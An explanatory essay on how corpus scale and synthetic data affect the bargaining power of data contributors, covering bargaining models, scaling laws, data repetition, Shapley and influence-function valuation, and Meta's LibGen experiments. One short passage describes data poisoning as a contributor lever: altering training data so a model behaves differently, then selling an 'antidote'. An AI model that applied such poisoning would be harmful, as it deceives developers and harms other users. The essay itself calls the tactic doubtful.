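# Do Synthetic Data and Scale Weaken the Bargaining Power of People Whose Data Trains AI?

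## What gives data contributors bargaining power

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta train large AI models on things people made, including web pages, books, news archives, photographs, computer code and conversations. The whole body of data used to train a model is called a corpus. A data contributor is any person or organisation whose writing, images, records or judgements go into building the model. Because developers need this material, contributors could in principle withhold it, or provide it only in return for payment or a say in how the models behave. Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms of this kind, and it grows with what the other side would lose without a deal.

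Scale and synthetic data may be weakening data contributors' bargaining power. Corpora have become so large that one person's work makes little difference to the result. Developers also train on synthetic data, which a model or program generates, and this may replace human-written text. How much power contributors still have depends on who they are, the stage at which their data enters, and how well a developer could do without them.

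### Who contributes, and at what stage

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content, which roughly shows who the contributors are. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is about a word or part of one). The most numerous contributors are surely ordinary members of the public. They wrote the pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and the pages that OpenAI crawled for itself, collected from about March 2013 to May 2026. Few of them ever made an agreement with a developer. A website's owner can tell OpenAI's crawler to stay away, but someone who posts on another person's site has no such control. Meta also trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram.

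Authors and publishers make a living from works they own. Developers buy some of those works. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists physical texts that the company acquired. Developers get other works through aggregators, the platforms and publishers that hold many people's work and can license it in bulk. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag (2025) names the Associated Press, News Corp, Condé Nast and Reddit among the firms that have signed such agreements, and argues that only large, concentrated rightsholders can get them. An aggregator's members do not automatically share its bargaining power. When Reddit licenses its archive, for example, the people who wrote the posts take no part in the negotiations.

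Professionals and users also contribute data later in the process. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work. It also trains on conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings, and Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions where users allow it.

These contributions enter at different points. The public, authors and aggregators matter most in pretraining, the first and largest stage, when a model learns to predict the text of a huge corpus. Expert work and preference data, in which people judge which of two answers is better, enter mainly in post-training, which uses smaller, chosen data and rewards to shape the model's skills and conduct. In retrieval, which happens after training, the system fetches documents when somebody asks a question and answers from them. OpenAI's partnerships may include the right to display a partner's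 content to users as well as access to private archives.

What a contributor can threaten to withhold depends on the stage at which a developer uses the data. Developers keep the web pages they have already copied for pretraining, so at that stage the public can mostly withhold only what it has yet to write. A newspaper whose articles are used for retrieval can cut off access to each day's news, but it may still be in a weak bargaining position. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes publishers losing readers and advertising revenue while language models use their content to answer queries, and a publisher in that state cannot hold out for long.

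### Outside options and an equal split

What a party is left with if talks fail is its outside option. A standard way to predict a bargain is to give each side its outside option first and then divide whatever extra value the agreement creates. If they divide it equally, then

price = *s* + ½ (*V* − *b* − *s*)

where *V* is the value of the model with the data, *b* is what the developer has without a deal, and *s* is what the sellers could earn elsewhere.

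Suppose a model is worth 100 with a certain body of data and 40 without it. The sellers act together and have no other buyer, so *s* is zero. A deal adds 60, of which the sellers get 30. Now suppose synthetic data raises the value of the model the developer can build alone from 40 to 90. The human data is just as good as before and the finished model is still worth 100, but a deal now adds only 10, of which the sellers get 5.

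In the next case, the developer's outside option is 40 again, but ten sellers bargain separately. Their data overlaps so much that once nine have sold, the tenth adds only 1. Each seller therefore faces a developer that would still have 99 without that seller's data, and gets half of the remaining 1, or 0.5. Together the ten get 5, though their combined data is still worth 60 to the developer.

| Situation | Value with the data | Developer's outside option | Sellers' total |
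|---|---|---|---|
| United sellers | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| United sellers, strong synthetic data | 100 | 90 | 5 |
| Ten separate sellers with overlapping data | 100 | 99 against each seller | 5 |
| Developer can take the data without a deal | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Substitution (synthetic data in place of human data) and dilution (many sellers, each nearly dispensable) both leave the sellers with 5, but the remedies differ. The ten diluted sellers can get back to 30 by forming a single body, whereas the sellers who face strong synthetic data have already united in the example and still get only 5.

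The problem of the ten sellers also arises in labour markets. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that must reach agreement with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to organise together. They unite if the firm can replace one group with the other, and bargain separately if it needs both. The arithmetic above gives the same pattern. Suppose the model's value falls to 40 if either of two sellers is missing. Bargaining separately, each can threaten a loss of 60 and collect 30, for a total of 60. A joint seller would collect only 30. Pooling is therefore a good strategy for people whose data overlaps, but may be a bad one for someone whose data is irreplaceable.

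In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) similarly recommend intermediaries that hold many people's data and negotiate over payment, reporting and permitted uses. Their argument draws on the economics of information. Competition pushes a price towards the cost of supplying one more unit, and one more copy of a text costs almost nothing. Producers therefore earn a return only where something limits copying, such as copyright, secrecy or market power.

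The equal split is only a convention. *Market Design for AI* (2026) sets out a more general version, in which an intermediary bargains for all creators with one AI firm and takes a share α of the gain, anywhere from nothing to all of it. With α at 0.2, the united sellers in the first example get 12 instead of 30. The model also assumes that all parties know each other's outside options, which is unrealistic. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades the summaries published under the AI Act, gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. A contributor who reads that summary learns that OpenAI used synthetic data, but not how much it used or how much worse the model would perform without human text, which OpenAI can test.

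The last row of the table is worse for sellers, because a developer that can lawfully and practically collect the data for free loses nothing when talks fail. According to OpenAI's summary, the company does not seek partnerships solely for publicly available data, which is consistent with the arithmetic. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a different fallback in an interview that Robertson reported for The Verge in September 2024. He said that if creators demanded that Meta stop using their content, Meta would simply not use it, and the outcome would not change much. He was claiming, in effect, that *b* is close to *V*. Buyers have a strong incentive to claim this whether or not it is true, and Zuckerberg did allow for partnerships where content is "really important and valuable".

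Sellers have outside options as well. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells creators' work and also trains an AI on it. When customers buy the AI's output instead, creators lose revenue and may leave. If they do, the platform loses their future sales and their training data. So when the platform sets prices, it has to consider whether creators will stay, even if it never negotiates with them.

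### Three ways to use data as leverage

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of how the public might put such threats into practice. Data leverage is the influence the public has over technology companies because the companies rely on its data. People exert it by harming a company's technology or helping a competitor's, or by credibly threatening to do so. The paper describes three "levers".

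In a *data strike*, people withhold or delete their data. In the example, a developer that takes the data freely has an outside option of 100, and a strike matters because it pushes that back towards 40. But data has diminishing returns, so a small strike against a company with billions of users removes only the least useful data. Strikers also get a worse service, because it learns less about them. Deleting data achieves little if the company keeps a model it trained on that data.

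*Conscious data contribution* means giving data to a rival. Diminishing returns help contributors here, because a rival with little data gains most from the first contributions. If about 20% of a system's users contributed their data, a competitor might reach around 80% of its best possible performance. In bargaining terms, a second buyer raises *s*. If the united sellers could get 20 elsewhere, the first developer would have to pay them 40 instead of 30. But a competitor also needs money and customers, and data that anyone may use, such as Wikipedia's, helps most the firms that can afford to train on it.

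*Data poisoning* alters data so that a model trained on it performs badly or behaves differently. A group might poison its contributions and then sell the "antidote". Vincent and colleagues rate this lever as the hardest to use and the most legally and ethically doubtful, since it works by deception and can hurt other users. If the company detects and discards the altered data, the poisoning has only the effect of a strike.

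The framework predates ChatGPT, and most of its examples are recommender systems, search engines and image classifiers. In a 2026 guide to data strikes, Vincent conceded that larger training sets have made it harder than ever for collective action to damage a model's general abilities. But general models are now used in many specialised fields, and in some of these a handful of people may hold the data or the expertise to judge the model's work. On this view, synthetic and licensed data shift leverage "toward scarce data" without eliminating it.

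### Marginal contribution, total value and behavioural influence

Arguments about what data is worth often go wrong because the parties are measuring different things. A contributor's *marginal contribution* is how much a model's performance changes when a developer adds or removes that contributor's data and changes nothing else. *Total value* is how much all the contributors' data adds when combined. In the ten-seller example, the marginal contribution is 1 and the total value is 60. Both figures are correct, and a developer will naturally quote the smaller one.

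In a lawsuit against Meta, an expert witness for the company put the effect of a single book at less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, no different from noise. Vincent replied in April 2025 that this figure is relevant only if every author acts alone. At the other extreme, a coalition of all the world's creators could be credited with 100% of the model's performance. Vincent thought both extremes unrealistic and wanted measurements for economic sectors, firms and interest groups, because the right group size depends on how well creators can organise, which experiments on a model cannot determine.

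Even total value is a poor guide to bargaining power if it means credit for what a model can do. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to make synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, and those earlier models had learned from human text. The people who wrote that text may have a moral claim to a share of the result, but they cannot support that claim with a threat because they cannot take the text back.

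*Behavioural influence* is the power to change what a model says or does, whether or not its general performance changes. If only two people have written at length about a small town's history, a model's answers about the town may depend almost entirely on their pages, even though removing those pages would not change any benchmark score and no developer would pay much for them. The two writers need no contract to have this influence, whereas a publisher can sell its archive for a good price and get no say in how the model behaves.

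### The erosion claim as premises

The claim that scale and synthetic data weaken contributors' bargaining power combines several claims, and evidence could refute some of them but not others.

1. **Dilution.** As a corpus grows, each contributor's marginal contribution falls towards zero. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) treats this as well established for single works in massive corpora. Contributors whose removal still causes a measurable loss in a very large model would be exceptions.
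2. **Separate sale.** Contributors bargain one by one, and their data overlaps, so prices follow marginal contribution and not total value. Working coalitions, or holders of data that nothing else can replace, would count against this.
3. **Substitution.** Synthetic data raises what a developer can build without a deal. Lee (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI*, expects it to ease the need to amass real-world data, though not to remove the problem completely. The test is how well models do when synthetic text replaces human text, and on which tasks.
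4. **Self-sufficiency.** Developers can go on making useful synthetic data without new human material. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) gives a reason for doubt: firms that already hold collected data can make better synthetic data from it, and records of unusual cases may become more valuable as synthetic data spreads.
5. **No influence without value.** Contributors who cannot affect a model's general performance cannot affect its behaviour either. A small set of documents that reliably changed a model's answers would be enough to refute this.

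Dilution and separate sale together are enough to lower prices, even without synthetic text. Substitution can also lower them, even when sellers are united, but only while self-sufficiency holds. The fifth premise extends the argument from money to control over what models do. If it is false, people with no prospect of payment may still have a good deal of power over models.

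## How one contributor's effect shrinks as the training corpus grows

Dilution, the first premise of the erosion claim, has a mathematical form. Researchers who train language models on different amounts of text find that loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls along a smooth curve as the data grows. They call such a curve a scaling law and use it to forecast how a large model will do before they pay to train it. For a model of fixed size, the usual form is

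L(D) = E + B / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and L(D) is the resulting loss. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, partly because language is unpredictable and partly because the model is only so big. The last term is the cost of having too little data. B sets how large that cost is, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as D grows.

### What a withdrawal costs the developer

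Suppose that contributors with a share *s* of the corpus withdraw, and that their text is no better or worse than the rest. The developer trains on (1 − s)D tokens instead of D, and the loss rises by

B/((1 − s)D)^β − B/D^β = B/D^β × ((1 − s)^(−β) − 1)

When *s* is small, this is very nearly βs × B/D^β. A contributor with *d* tokens has a share of d/D, so removing their text raises the loss by about βBd / D^(1+β). A larger corpus reduces this effect in two ways, because the same text makes up a smaller share of the whole and because removing any given share raises the loss by less.

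The best-known estimates of B and β date from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, fitted the law to them, and used the results to build a model called Chinchilla. They rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 when they published it, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical corpus. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the unrounded figures and also found that Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early. Their fit to 240 of the models gives a β of 0.366 and raises B from 411 to 2,085. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, got a β of 0.435 on a newer corpus, using small models of up to 600 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

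The table applies the formula to all three estimates, each with its own B.

| Rise in loss after removing | β = 0.285 (2022) | β = 0.366 (2024) | β = 0.435 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens from 100 billion | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 |
| 1 billion tokens from 10 trillion | 0.0000023 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000016 |
| Ratio of the two | about 370 | about 540 | about 750 |
| 30% of 10 trillion tokens | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

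The estimates of each loss differ by less than a factor of two. By every estimate, a billion tokens, or roughly 10,000 books, matter several hundred times less in the larger corpus.

Most of that fall occurs because a billion tokens make up 1% of a 100-billion-token corpus but only 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token one, a factor of 100. On the 2022 fit, diminishing returns reduce the effect by only a further factor of 3.7. A group whose output grows with the corpus therefore loses much less of its effect than one that keeps the same billion tokens. If the group always has 1% of the text, its withdrawal raises loss by 0.0009 at 100 billion tokens and by 0.0002 at 10 trillion.

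A rise in loss of 0.0000023 means that, on average, the model gives the correct next token a probability about two parts in a million lower. One book of 100,000 tokens would account for a ten-thousandth of that drop, so a developer can argue that a single book is worth nothing. Losing 30% of the corpus lowers the same probability by about 0.9%.

Whether 0.9% is a serious threat depends on what the developer would have to spend to make up for it. The full scaling law also includes model size, so this can be estimated. If 30% of the text were removed from a 10-trillion-token corpus used to train a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, the developer could reach the original loss by making the model about 37% larger on the 2022 fit, or 20% larger on the 2024 one. Training would need no more computation than before, because there would be less text to process, but the larger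 model would cost more to run each time someone used it. If the developer wanted only general performance, that extra running cost would limit what it would pay even a very large and united group.

The formula treats all tokens as interchangeable, but the tokens lost in a real withdrawal would not be. If the withdrawn 30% included everything written in some language, average loss might rise only a little while the model became useless in that language. The formula also fails for very large withdrawals. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the data term grows without limit as unique data runs out, whereas a real model's loss levels off at that of an uninformed guess. The estimates for a 30% withdrawal are therefore reasonable, but the formula is unsuitable for estimating the effect of a 99% withdrawal.

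### Data points that lose value slowly

A law for the whole corpus describes only the average contributor. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, made the first thorough study of how the value of single data points changes with scale. They measured the marginal contribution of a data point z to a model trained on k other points chosen at random. They repeated this a thousand or more times for each data point at each of a range of dataset sizes, which in their first experiment ran from 100 to 1,000. The average contribution followed the law

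c(z) / k^α(z)

where c(z) sets how large a point's contribution is and α(z) how fast it shrinks as the dataset grows. Both vary from point to point.

Covert and colleagues tested three simple classifiers (logistic regression, support vector machines and two-layer neural networks) on film reviews, small photographs and measurements from a particle-physics experiment. Across the nine combinations, the law explained between 93% and 99% of the variation in average contributions. The exponents varied widely but were most often between 1 and 1.5. This agrees with the corpus-level law, which implies an average exponent of 1 + β, or about 1.3 to 1.4 using the estimates above.

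The difference between an exponent of 1 and one of 1.5 matters more as a dataset grows. If the dataset grows 100-fold, a point with an exponent of 1 keeps a hundredth of its value and a point with an exponent of 1.5 keeps a thousandth, so the more valuable of two points can become the less valuable. Covert and colleagues checked this by adding 20 photographs to an existing collection. In a collection of 100, photographs picked for their value at that size raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a random choice. In a collection of 1,000, photographs picked the same way raised accuracy by 0.05 points, no better than a random choice.

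In logistic regression, the points that lose value slowly tend to lie near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to another. This is plausibly because a clear case, such as a review full of praise, mostly repeats what the model learns from other clear cases, while a hard case can still correct a model that has seen thousands of examples. Perhaps texts that resolve questions other texts leave open also lose value slowly in a language model's corpus. But even with an exponent of 1, a contribution's value halves when the data doubles. Owners of such texts would therefore gain bargaining power relative to other contributors but still lose it relative to the developer.

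How far any of this applies to language models is uncertain. The law's predictions already became less accurate when Covert and colleagues extended them beyond 2,500 data points, and nobody appears to have tested the law directly on a language model.

The nearest evidence comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much information models store about particular texts, as distinct from general patterns of language. The study trained hundreds of language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the training text exceeded that capacity, the models stored less about each text and more about general patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens could store about 0.002 bits per token, or fewer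 than 200 bits about a 100,000-token book, if its capacity were spread evenly over the training text.

Morris and colleagues predict that, with most modern language models, nobody could reliably tell whether an average text had been in the training data. We would expect this if each text's effect shrinks as the corpus grows. But detectability doesn't measure a text's value, because a text can improve a model's general abilities without leaving a recognisable trace.

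### The value of the whole corpus

Under the scaling law, one contributor's data has a negligible effect, but the corpus as a whole is very valuable. On the 2022 fit, growing the corpus from 100 billion to 10 trillion tokens lowers loss by 0.22, about 25 times as much as removing 30% of the larger corpus would raise it.

The choice of text matters as well as the amount. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what people call algorithmic progress may be due to better data, although the estimates are very uncertain. A small-scale experiment from September 2026 is consistent with this. The researchers chose a published training method and a public corpus to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient,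 so a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the computation. Better model design and training methods brought a 3.7-fold gain.

The researchers gave several reasons for caution. Their largest training runs used only 10^19 arithmetic operations. Small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have limited capacity. Better model design may have helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot detect. The figures would also have differed with other benchmarks, or with other corpora to represent each year.

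Most of the corpora behind the 12-fold figure were different selections from the same Common Crawl archive, so much of the gain came from developers' skill in extracting and filtering pages, which contributors cannot withhold. However, filtering favours the people whose pages survive it. If a filter keeps 2% of the archive, each surviving site's share of the training text is 50 times its share of the archive.

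That advantage may fade as computation grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample when trained for enough passes over the data. Large models even improved when the researchers added pages with their words in random order.

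Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens could start to outperform training on a standard filtered version of it at about 10^30 operations. This is a very long extrapolation, since that budget is a hundred billion times the largest in the 2019–2025 comparison. If the estimate is right, nearly everyone's text will eventually be useful to developers, and the sites that used to pass the filter will make up a small part of the training data. The public's combined contribution would grow, but each person's share would become even smaller.

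### Repeated training on the same text

A developer that loses part of its corpus can also train on the remainder for several epochs, or complete passes over the data. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), research from 2023 showed that training for about four epochs worked almost as well as training on fresh text, and that meaningful gains continued until about the sixteenth epoch.

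Chai and Xiong (2026) have since measured the value of repetition more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with models that saw only fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs when the training budget per parameter was modest, and after about ten when it was large.

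A developer can offset most of the effect of a partial withdrawal by repeating some of its remaining data. In the example of the 10-trillion-token corpus, a developer that loses 30% still has 7 trillion tokens and can train on 3 trillion of them twice, using the same amount of computation as before. If a repeated token is worth 0.87 of a fresh one, the developer has the equivalent of 9.6 trillion fresh tokens. On the 2022 fit, this cuts the rise in loss by about nine-tenths, from 0.009 to about 0.0009. This estimate assumes that results from small models hold for much larger ones, and that the developer was not already repeating its data. Repetition also cannot restore facts that only the missing texts contained.

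Too much repetition makes a model fit its training text so closely that it predicts new text worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that this happens after fewer repetitions in larger models. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3 epochs did better than a 700-million-parameter model trained for 10. Chai and Xiong also found that, on a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

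Qin and colleagues describe a limit on how much a model can gain from repeated training text. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted law implies that endless repetition helps a model with 600 million parameters about as much as four more corpora of the same size would, but helps a model with 3 billion only about as much as two would. They also conclude that repeats are worth less when a model has more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong conclude the opposite. They read the value of repeats from measured loss curves and argue that inferring it from a fitted formula, as Qin and colleagues did, magnifies small errors. Chai and Xiong's evidence is more direct, but neither team trained a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

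Better training methods can get more out of the same corpus. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer with unlimited computation could do with 200 million tokens. The researchers repeated the text, applied up to 30 times the usual amount of a standard safeguard against overfitting, and averaged the predictions of several models. Five models together matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much data, and the researchers estimated the limit at 5.17 times. In a separate test on mathematical text, repetition and averaging with 4 billion tokens gave better results than ordinary training on 73 billion.

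Such methods improve the developer's outside option, but by less than a five-fold saving in data suggests. Kim and colleagues found that loss fell with extra data at about the same rate under the old and new methods, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that holds, a five-fold saving lowers B by about a third, and removing a given share of the corpus raises loss by about two-thirds as much as before. A developer that wants the best possible model still has a use for all the text.

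Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold. For now, a developer that has trained on its corpus only once or twice can make up for withdrawn text by training on the remaining text again. As computation continues to grow faster than text, developers will reach the point where further repetition no longer helps, and it will then be harder to make up for new writing that a large group withholds.

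## How a contributor's share of a model's value is measured

A scaling law gives the effect of an average stretch of text. An author or newspaper seeking payment needs a figure for their own work, and so does a pool of contributors dividing a payment among its members. Every method of getting such a figure compares the model with a real or hypothetical version that lacks some of the data, but the methods can give very different figures for the same book.

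### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct method is to train the model twice, once with a contributor's data and once without it, and compare the results. This is called leave-one-out. If v(N) is the performance of a model trained on data from everyone in a group N, contributor *i*'s leave-one-out value is

v(N) − v(N without *i*)

which is the marginal contribution. The method needs an extra training run for every contributor, and that is infeasible for large language models, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026).

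A developer could afford to test a few contributors, but the results would be noisy. Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, because training starts from random numbers and takes the texts in random order. Suppose benchmark scores vary between such runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and one book raises the score by 0.001 points. The developer would need 80,000 runs with the book and 80,000 without it for the book's effect to reach just twice the standard error. A realistic test of one book will therefore almost never distinguish a small effect from zero.

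Leave-one-out also assumes that everyone else's data stays in place. Suppose two archives hold the same information, which adds 1 to the model's value. If either archive is removed, the other still supplies the information, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0, even though removing both would lower the model's value by 1. The opposite error occurs when two sources are useful only together, like a set of exam questions and a separately published answer key. If the pair adds 1 to the model's value, removing either source eliminates that whole gain, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2.

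### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both errors. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time in random order, and that the developer trains a new model whenever someone joins. Each newcomer gets credit for the improvement. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

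The sum runs over every group S that does not include *i*. There are n contributors in total and |S| in the group. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before *i*, and the second is the value *i* adds by joining them.

Whichever of the two identical archives joins first gets 1, and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. The exam questions and the answer key also get one half each, because the credit goes to whichever joins second. Shapley values add up to the whole improvement over a model that has none of the contributors' data, which makes them suitable for dividing a payment.

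An exact calculation needs a model for every possible group of contributors, which means 1,024 models for ten contributors and more than a million for 20. Researchers usually sample some of the orders in which contributors' data could be added instead, but with 20 contributors even 100 orders take about 2,000 training runs. The samples are also noisy. Using simple classifiers, Covert and colleagues found that the same data point often improved a model when added to some random collections of data and made it worse when added to others. Their best procedures still needed many samples to average out this variation.

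Jiachen Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that Shapley values can be estimated during a single run of language-model training by adding up each text's estimated effect at every step, which makes the calculation practical. But these values measure a text's effect in that run, and a model trained without the text might have learned the same thing from another one.

### How synthetic copies dilute a share

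Suppose that only one archive holds the information, and someone adds *m* synthetic copies that reword it without adding anything new. If each copy counts as a contributor, there are *m* + 1 equal contributors. The original gets credit only in the orders where it is added first, so its share falls from 1 to 1/(*m* + 1). With nine copies, it keeps a tenth. The copies could not exist without the human archive, so the model depends on it as much as before, but the Shapley formula does not reflect where a text came from.

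A rival seller who made the nine copies would collect 90% of the payment, and a developer that made them could keep that 90%.

To remove the incentive to copy data, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar proposed in 2019 to shrink each source's Shapley share according to its similarity to the other sources. If every exact duplicate halves the share, two sellers with identical archives get a quarter each instead of a half. If one of them submits a second copy, each of the three archives gets a twelfth, and the copier's total falls from a quarter to a sixth. Copying is no longer profitable, but the honest seller's share also falls, from a quarter to a twelfth.

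The Banzhaf value, another alternative, averages what a contributor adds to every possible group of the others, giving each group equal weight. It also removes the profit from copying and hurts the contributor whose data was copied.

| Rule | Original's share with 1 copy | Original's share with 9 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value, halved for each duplicate | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
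| Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Original and copies count as one contributor | 1 | 1 |

Penalties for similarity deter sellers from copying data, because they lose money by doing so. But the same penalties would give a developer that generates its own synthetic data a reason to make copies, since every copy would reduce what it owes contributors.

The last rule in the table protects the original by treating a text and everything derived from it as one contributor. Another rule averages only over orders in which a copy joins after its source. The original then gets 1, and a synthetic version gets credit only for what it adds, such as a clearer explanation.

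Both rules require a record of where each synthetic text came from. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) propose attaching such records to datasets, trained models and intermediate results. Current practice is far from this. They cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, which found that over 70% omitted licence information, and they expect some developers to resist disclosing how they process data. Even with full disclosure, the record would be of limited use for text that a general-purpose model generated without being given a particular document to work from, because that text could have millions of sources.

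### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what would happen if a developer removed a text and retrained, without doing the retraining. The usual formula is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training text, z′ is an output of interest and L is the model's loss. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would make it worse at predicting z the fastest, and removing z from training would push the parameters roughly that way. H describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained model, and its inverse converts the push into an actual shift. The remaining term, ∇L(z′), gives the effect of that shift on the output. A high score means that the model would probably become worse at producing z′ if z had not been in the corpus.

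Since z′ can be any output, influence functions can measure behavioural influence as well as general performance.

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. The standard fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer matches leave-one-out. For a language model, H is also too large to invert, so researchers have to approximate it. The approximation that takes the least compute ignores curvature, while better ones need at least one extra pass over the training data.

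Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. One pattern involved words like "anymore", which normally need a negative sentence. Removing the examples cut accuracy on this pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had been learning from them.

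The influence scores were more accurate for some kinds of query than others. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences for a query like "There are few cars" contained the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a simple keyword search got 100%, and the scores were more accurate in models trained on less text. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Most of the other high-ranking sentences were less directly related to the query. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris without France. These sentences may have helped the model, but a payment scheme based on the scores would pay many people who never stated the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in such scores could lead to unfair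 compensation.

The Wikipedia experiment also shows how hard it is to remove a fact from a model. Of 3,221 facts with reasonable support in the corpus, the full model correctly identified about 660 on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with other mentions of the rarer names, and retrained the model. The new model still identified about 400 of the 660. Some mentions probably escaped the filter, and a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by picking plausible answers. Even so, the people who wrote the removed sentences could not have eliminated most of these facts from the model by withdrawing their text.

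Results are no better for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

Influence functions do better at identifying groups of useful texts. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models. Removing high-scoring sentences that did not contain the pattern itself lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Checking the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, which would be a minor cost for a large developer but a serious one for a writers' association. The same check on a commercial model would cost far more.

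### Removing a whole source

A developer can also remove everything from one publisher, website or genre and retrain the model. This takes one training run per source instead of one per text, and the effect is more likely to be distinguishable from noise.

The result depends on what, if anything, replaces the removed data. If the developer trains on less text, the test measures the loss of quantity and content together. If the developer substitutes other text, the test measures how much better the source is than its replacement. The second figure is usually more relevant to a negotiation, because the replacement is part of the developer's outside option.

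dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training* reports that Meta ran tests in which it replaced some of the training data for its Llama models with books from LibGen, a pirate library. The details emerged in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright lawsuit by a group of authors. Adding science, technology and fiction books improved performance by 4.5% on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and adding fiction alone improved it by 6%. Gains reached 5.5% on SIQA, a benchmark of questions about social situations.

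Meta got a different result in another test. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes an internal message about experiments with LibGen fiction in 2022, which described the upside as "negligible". The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the models, the proportion of books and the benchmarks may all have differed. But they show how much freedom a developer has to choose which figure to quote.

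Meta also used LibGen to decide what to buy. According to the authors' filing, staff planned to measure performance with different amounts of LibGen data and "use that to decide which licenses to buy". An engineer later testified that Meta did not go ahead with one publisher because 90% of its catalogue was already in LibGen. Meta was therefore considering only the value of the remaining 10%, however useful the whole catalogue was.

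A removal test at full scale costs about as much as training the model, so developers normally test small models on samples and extrapolate. Jia and colleagues would like small sellers to have access to such trials, but they list as an open problem whether the estimates hold for other model designs, other kinds of data and more complex tasks. Research on data filtering found that text which made small models worse could improve larger ones, which is a reason to worry that the estimates may not hold.

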